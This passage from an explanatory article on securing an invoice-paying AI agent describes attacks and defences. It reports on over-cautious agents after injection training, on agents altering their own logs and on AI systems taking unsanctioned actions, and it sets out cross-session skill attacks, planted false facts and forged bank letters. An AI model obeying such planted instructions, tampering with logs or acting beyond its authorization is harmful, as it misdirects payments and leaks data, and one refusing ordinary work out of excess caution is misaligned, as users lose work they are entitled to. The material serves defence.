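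Wang and colleagues built their catalogue by following citations from 15 initial works, so it isn't exhaustive, and a benchmark outside it might cover more. They also rated the benchmarks without an independent second coder.

Building a complete benchmark would also be hard because one run can have several defensible graphs. Two annotators may disagree about whether the agent depended on a passage that it read but didn't need. Without an accepted way to score such cases, operators have little basis for comparing the accuracy of tracing products.

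### Files that one skill leaves for another

A source is easier to lose track of when its text reaches a later session through a file. Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, studied this problem in October. (They are a different team from the one behind the provenance-sensitivity audit.)

In their main example, an attacker controls two skills. The first has the agent summarize customer support records in a file and add a note requesting an extra upload. In a new session, the user asks the agent to submit the summary to the company's support portal. The second skill directs the agent to carry out any pending actions in the file, so the agent also sends a copy to the attacker. The earlier conversation is gone, and nothing in the file shows that the request came from a skill rather than the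 user.

The researchers built 270 attack cases from 30 two-session tasks. Some planted instructions, as in this example, while others planted false facts or mixed in private data. Across seven models, the attack success rate ranged from 46.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 77.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. In 53.0% of all runs, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so a user who checked only the requested work would have missed the attack.

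False facts succeeded through the intended file most often, at 61.0%, compared with 49.5% for planted instructions and 40.0% for private data. This is a concern for the invoice agent, since a file from an earlier session could contain a false claim that someone had already verified Northfield's new account.

The researchers' defence, SkillRelayGuard, keeps a record of where each file came from:

1. At the end of a session, it collects the user's task, the skill text that the agent read, the tool calls and the changes to files.
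2. A language model links skills to files. For each link, it must cite the skill's text, a tool call that carried it out and the resulting change in the file. A program checks that the cited evidence exists.
3. The program stores the link with the file's content hash, outside the folder where the agent can write.
4. When a later session reads that version of the file, the host adds the record to the context, with a warning that the file cannot extend what the user authorized.
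5. Before certain operations, such as submitting a file, a separate model checks the request against the user's task and the original materials. The agent receives its advice but makes the final decision.

Across three agent set-ups, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 69.5% to 10.9% and raised task completion from 79.6% to 87.5%. The researchers also tested the defence's two interventions separately on GPT-5.3-Codex.

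| Version | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| Record added when the agent reads the file | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Review before the operation | 25.9% | 95.2% |
| Both | 17.4% | 90.4% |

Telling the agent where a file came from prevented few attacks. The difference was only 11 of 270 cases, which could be chance. The review was much more effective, but the reviewing model could also see the provenance records. The records may therefore still be useful, even though adding them to the agent's context wasn't enough.

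Liao and colleagues ran each case once per set-up, and they tested the separate interventions on only one model. GPT-5.4 linked skills to files, reviewed the operations and judged whether attacks had succeeded, so an attack it missed could have gone undetected in both the defence and the scoring. The guarded agents faced only attack cases, so the results don't show how often the reviewer would flag legitimate work. The defence took an average of 91.5 seconds per case, or 40.2% of the running time.

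### Storage, private data and altered logs

Text takes little storage, even for an agent that rereads its context at every turn. Suppose an invoice run has 15 turns, with a context that averages 25,000 tokens and reaches 40,000 by the end. At about four bytes per token, saving the whole context every turn takes 1.5 megabytes. Saving each piece once and referring to it by its hash takes about 0.16 megabytes plus a small index, so 1,000 runs would need less than 0.2 gigabytes. Screenshots and large attachments would take much more.

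Protecting private data is the harder problem. A log that an operator can use to explain the payment contains bank details, contract passages and e-mails, and perhaps passwords that a tool returned by mistake. Anyone who breaks into the log gets all of them. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less, restricting access, encrypting the records and setting limits on how long to keep them.

But if the company deletes account numbers from its logs, it can't check whether the account it paid was the one in the letter. It could instead replace each number with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that requires a secret key to compute. Equal numbers would still match, but someone without the key couldn't find a number by trying all 100 million possibilities, as they could with an ordinary hash. Replaying the payment would still require the original text. A reasonable compromise is to keep full contexts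 for as long as the company needs to discover a wrong payment, perhaps a few months, and only the graph and keyed hashes after that.

An agent with permission to write files might also alter its own log, by mistake or because of a hostile instruction, so the host should write the log somewhere the agent can't reach. SkillRelayGuard stores its records this way, but Liao and colleagues tested attacks on the user's task, not attempts to change the records.

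The company can make later changes detectable by linking the log entries in a hash chain:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ + entryᵢ)

Each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system or an outside party. Those copies also matter if the company has to prove to an insurer or its bank that it didn't edit the log itself. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signed or tamper-evident logs in the descriptions of the main systems they compared.

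If the entries contain only hashes of private text, the company can later delete the text without breaking the chain. An auditor could then confirm the order of events but not read what the agent saw. The chain also can't reveal an event that the host never recorded, or show whether a recorded inference is correct. If an investigator wrongly links the payment to the letter and logs that link, the chain shows only that nobody has changed the entry since.

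## What limits the damage when a source turns out to be hostile?

Tracing a wrong payment doesn't bring the money back, so the furniture maker also needs defences that work before or during a run. It can use a model trained to ignore instructions from sources without authority, have the host check where data came from before a sensitive action, and limit what the agent can do. Training helps only if the model resists the attack, but the other two defences can work even when the model is completely fooled.

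### Training the model to resist

Developers often train a model to resist prompt injection by attacking it themselves. An automated attacker writes injections, and the developer keeps those that work and trains the model to complete the user's task despite them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks produces a better-defended model.

The researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each set of injections, using either reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing the task safely, or imitation of correct actions. They tested each copy on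 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent work, with three attacks that weren't used in training. The table shows the success rate of the most successful attack against each copy.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
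| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. But each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so only the first row shows a gap of more than two tasks. The results show that training on more attacks doesn't ensure a better defence, but they are only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

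He et al. think the attack programs repeat themselves. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can reword the trick and reuse it on hundreds of tasks. Both programs have checks to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording.

PIPETTE measures differences in technique instead. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm reduces these descriptions to a list of basic techniques, and a grader scores from 0 to 1 how well the list explains each new attack. The attacker then earns an extra reward:

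extra reward = success × (1 − score)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A working attack gets nothing extra if the known techniques explain it completely, and an extra 0.8 if they explain it with a score of 0.2. The techniques PIPETTE found against Qwen3-4B explained a set of unseen attacks with an average score of about 0.60, compared with about 0.20 for RL-Hammer's.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against PIPETTE-trained agents in under 0.5% of attempts on average for both small models. Attackers who could rewrite an injection about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 test tasks, across three models. The researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the 10% comes from a stress test of weak spots. It is also only four tasks, so the true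 rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. These attackers used a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better.

Training can also make an agent too cautious to be useful. When He and colleagues trained Llama by imitation, its completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40.2% to about 16%. PIPETTE gives the model feedback on individual tokens as well as on the whole run, and Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks after this training than before (64.95% against 61.86%). Filters can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. According to Help Net Security, the filter PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE under one attack. But PromptGuard discards any document it flags, and the agent using it finished only 16.19% of users' tasks, compared with 58.10% for the agent trained with PIPETTE.

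The main gap for the furniture maker is that the training doesn't cover every source. The paper by He and colleagues assumes that an attacker can change tool results but not the system prompt, where many hosts put tool manifests and skill descriptions. A skill's full instructions often arrive as a tool result, but the agent is supposed to follow them. The training also wouldn't protect against the forged letter about Northfield's bank details, which contains no instruction that the agent could ignore.

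### How a host can check where an argument came from

A host can enforce a rule about sources without asking the model to judge them. Security engineers call this information-flow control. For the payment to Northfield, it could work like this:

1. The host labels each piece of data with its source, such as the clerk, the approved account list or the supplier folder.
2. When a program or a model makes a new value from existing ones, the host gives the new value all their labels.
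3. Before a sensitive call, the host compares the labels on each argument with a policy that lists the sources allowed to supply it.
4. If an argument has a label that isn't on the list, the host refuses the call or asks a person.

In symbols, if y is made from x₁ to xₙ, then:

L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

The call goes ahead only if every source named in the labels on each argument's value is one that the policy permits for that argument.

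| Argument | Value | Label | Permitted sources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Northfield Timber | Clerk | Clerk | Allowed |
| Amount | £4,200 | Supplier's e-mail | Supplier's e-mail, clerk | Allowed |
| Account | Ending 3307 | Supplier folder | Approved account list | Refused |

The host refuses this payment even if the model is certain that the letter is genuine.

But a language model mixes everything it reads. If one model reads the request, the invoice and the letter before it writes the payment call, any argument in the call could depend on any of them. Every argument would then carry every label, and the host would refuse every payment.

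Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich addressed this problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with CaMeL, a system that divides the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task. The second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values such as an invoice total. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks the policy before each tool call.

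For the clerk's request, the program might fetch the e-mail, extract the amount, look up Northfield's account in the approved list and make the payment. If the e-mail also contains an instruction to send the supplier contracts, the planning model never reads it, and no step in the program sends contracts. At worst, the instruction could corrupt the extracted amount.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some tasks don't suit a plan written in advance. If the clerk asks the agent to follow an attached checklist, for example, the steps are in a document that the planning model can't read.

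In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft also used AgentDojo to test a more flexible system called Fides. It lets the model plan one step at a time, but can store untrusted results in variables that the model passes on without reading. If the model has to read one of these results, its later actions are also labeled untrusted. How many tasks the agent can no longer complete therefore depends on how often it has to read untrusted text before a sensitive step.

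Skills are awkward for both designs because the planning model has to read SKILL.md to follow the skill, and that lets the skill's author write part of the plan. But the policy on arguments would still apply, so a poisoned invoice skill could add a step to the plan but wouldn't be allowed to supply an account number.

The labels also have to cover decisions. If the program pays only when an e-mail confirms delivery, the e-mail influences the payment without supplying any of its arguments. Someone also has to write the policy, which will block legitimate payments if it is too strict and allow payment to the forged account if it is too loose.

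### Giving the agent fewer privileges

The Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance in May 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It describes a procurement agent much like the furniture maker's. An organization gives the agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every call. Security specialists call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy.

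OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a security non-profit, recommends giving each skill its own limited credentials instead of sharing one set of keys across the whole agent. The invoice skill's key would only allow it to read invoices, and the payment tool would hold its own key outside the model's context. An attacker who stole the invoice skill's key could read invoices but couldn't send money.

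The account checker needs no internet connection, so the company can run it in a container without one. If the script tries to upload an invoice, the connection fails. For skills that do need the network, OWASP recommends a list of permitted domains instead of a general permission. OWASP's example of a secure backup skill doesn't follow this advice, because it requests outbound access without naming a domain.

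The company can also split the agent's work between two agents. An earlier OWASP project page repeats the developer Simon Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The invoice agent has all three. The furniture maker could have one agent read supplier e-mail, with no ability to open contracts or send anything, and another make payments. If the first agent passes on only fixed fields, such as an invoice number and an amount, a hostile sentence in the e-mail can't reach the second.

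Limits on amounts help when everything else has failed. If the payment tool can send at most £20,000 a day and the company would notice a fraud within three days, the company can lose about £60,000 at most. The payment tool has to enforce the limit itself, because a limit written in the system prompt works only if the model follows it.

### Why people approve too readily

The clerk could approve each payment herself, but she will stop reading the requests carefully if nearly all of them are harmless. If she handles 40 requests each workday and one in 5,000 is hostile, she will see a hostile one about once every six months.

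Research on phone apps shows that people pay little attention to permission requests. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found in *Android Permissions* that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when they installed it. In their survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Coding agents ask for permission much more often than phones do, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those actions were presumably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but it does mean that they learn to expect harmless requests.

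Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the agencies' concern that agents may act faster than people can review their actions.

A careful clerk may also lack the information she needs. "Pay Northfield Timber £4,200 to the account ending 3307?" looks reasonable to someone who doesn't remember the right account. A better request would add that the account isn't on the approved list and that the number came from a letter filed two days ago. The host should write this text, since an agent misled by the letter may describe the account as verified.

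The company should also ask for approval less often. If the host automatically pays approved accounts up to a limit, the clerk might see two requests a week instead of 40 a day. A sandbox similarly reduces approval requests from coding agents. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in its internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that stayed inside the sandbox.

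The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions. Agreement may add little if all the agents read the same forged letter. A phone call to Northfield would be an independent check.

### Which failures each defence stops

The table applies the defences to the invoice agent, assuming that the company has set up the labels and permissions described above and that mail can go only to known addresses.

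| Failure | Trained model | Source labels | Narrow privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice e-mail asks for the supplier contracts | Usually stops it | Stop it, because the e-mail can't add a step | Stop it, because the agent reading the e-mail can't open contracts |
| A currency converter's manifest asks for payment records to go to an outside auditor | Uncertain, since PIPETTE's tests didn't cover manifests | Stop it if manifests may not supply mail addresses | Stop it, because the address is unknown |
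| The invoice skill's script uploads invoices | No help once the script runs | No help unless the labels follow data into the script | Stop it, because the script has no network access |
| A forged letter changes Northfield's account | No help, because the letter needs no instruction | Stop it | Stop it if the payment tool accepts only approved accounts |
| Northfield asks for a rival's prices in an e-mail | Usually stops it | Stop it if the e-mail can't add a step | May not stop it in an agent that can read prices and send mail |
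| An employee has put a false account on the approved list | No help | No help | Limit the loss |

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions, as Northfield's request for a rival's prices shows. Suppose the furniture maker hasn't split the agent, so the same agent may read price lists and send e-mail to Northfield. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent send Northfield the rival's prices. Labels can help if they also record who may receive each piece of data. The rival's price list could be labeled so that only the rival and the furniture maker's staff may see it.

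The false account on the approved list is harder to guard against because the list is authorized to supply account numbers. If an employee believed the forged letter and updated the list, the agent would follow every rule and still pay the attacker. The company therefore has to protect the list, for example by requiring two people and a phone call for each change. It could also hold the first payment to a changed account for a few days, which gives Northfield time to complain that its money hasn't arrived.

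An honest source can also be wrong. Northfield's invoice is a permitted source for the amount, but Northfield may bill for timber it never delivered. Comparing the invoice with the warehouse's delivery record would catch this if the warehouse keeps that record independently.

### What official guidance asks for

In their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August. The furniture maker's plans are less cautious, since paying suppliers from a company account is hard to describe as low-risk. Read literally, the joint guidance would let the agent prepare payments, but a person would have to release them.

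For organizations that do deploy agents, the agencies recommend minimal permissions, approved lists of tools and versions, isolation, and a separate cryptographic identity for each agent. They also recommend preventing agents from writing to logs or changing their own privileges, and increasing an agent's independence gradually as the organization learns how the agent behaves.

Some of their advice lacks strong evidence. They recommend a standard format for tool descriptions that avoids persuasive language, but automatic paraphrasing helped only slightly in the A2M study.

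The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned or unintended actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says formal guidance will eventually replace it. The NCSC advises operators to always run agents in a "robust sandbox" and to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. DIGIT adds that network access should be off by default where possible. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC prefers a disconnected environment with the tools and information already downloaded. A disconnected environment would suit a test of a new invoice skill better than it would suit the live agent, which has to reach the bank.

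Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that the NCSC also recommends short-lived credentials, tamper-proof logs and an identity for each agent that is separate from any human user's. It also describes a commercial product that is marketed as enforcing such controls and has undergone an independent assessment. The assessment examined how well the product protects itself, not whether it stops every harmful action by an agent, which a buyer would still have to test.

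OWASP's list of skill risks ranks malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical, and excessive privileges and weak isolation as high. It recommends pinning skills to a content hash, checking signatures, isolating each skill in its own process and keeping an inventory. The June 2026 edition is only version 0.5, and it needs checking against its sources. For example, it says simple pattern matching missed 13.4% of skills with critical issues, but in Snyk's study 13.4% was the share of all scanned skills that had critical flaws.

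### Removing a bad skill after installation

Delisting a skill leaves installed copies in place, as it did with the cloned Paperclip skills. Uninstalling a malicious skill may not be enough either. OWASP warns that the skill can write instructions into an agent's memory or identity file, or schedule a program on the computer, and that these can remain afterwards. An OWASP timeline reports that ClawHavoc skills wrote to both memory and identity files.

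If the invoice skill turned out to be malicious, the furniture maker could respond in this order:

1. Stop every agent that uses the skill and disconnect the affected computers, but keep the logs and one isolated copy of the skill as evidence.
2. Search the inventory, users' folders, project folders and the company's repository for the skill's name and hash. Remove every copy and block the hash, so that nobody reinstalls it by opening an old project.
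3. Revoke every password, key and login token that the skill could have read. Issue new ones only to computers that are clean, or the malware may steal those too.
4. Check the agent's memory, identity files, settings, other skills and scheduled programs for changes since the installation.
5. Review the payments and e-mails from every run that loaded the skill, and contact the bank and any affected suppliers.
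6. Restart the agent with few permissions and watch its first runs.

OWASP's incident checklist covers isolating agents, revoking credentials, checking whether the attack spread to other systems and notifying the registry. It doesn't include deleting the skill or cleaning the agent's memory, although OWASP's list of risks describes attacks that persist there. A company that followed only the checklist could restart an agent that still had the attacker's instructions.

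If the company has recorded which run wrote each memory note, an engineer can clean up by deleting only the notes from runs that loaded the skill. Otherwise, the company may have to restore the whole memory to its state before the installation and lose legitimate notes as well. Short-lived credentials also help, because an attacker can use a stolen key for much less time if it expires after an hour rather than a year.

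The damage also depends on where the skill's script ran. If it ran in a disposable container with no network and no access to other files, the company can discard the container. If it ran directly on an employee's computer, it could have changed almost anything the employee could, and an engineer who finds no trace of it can't be sure there is none. Reinstalling the computer from a clean copy is then safer than searching for what the script might have left.
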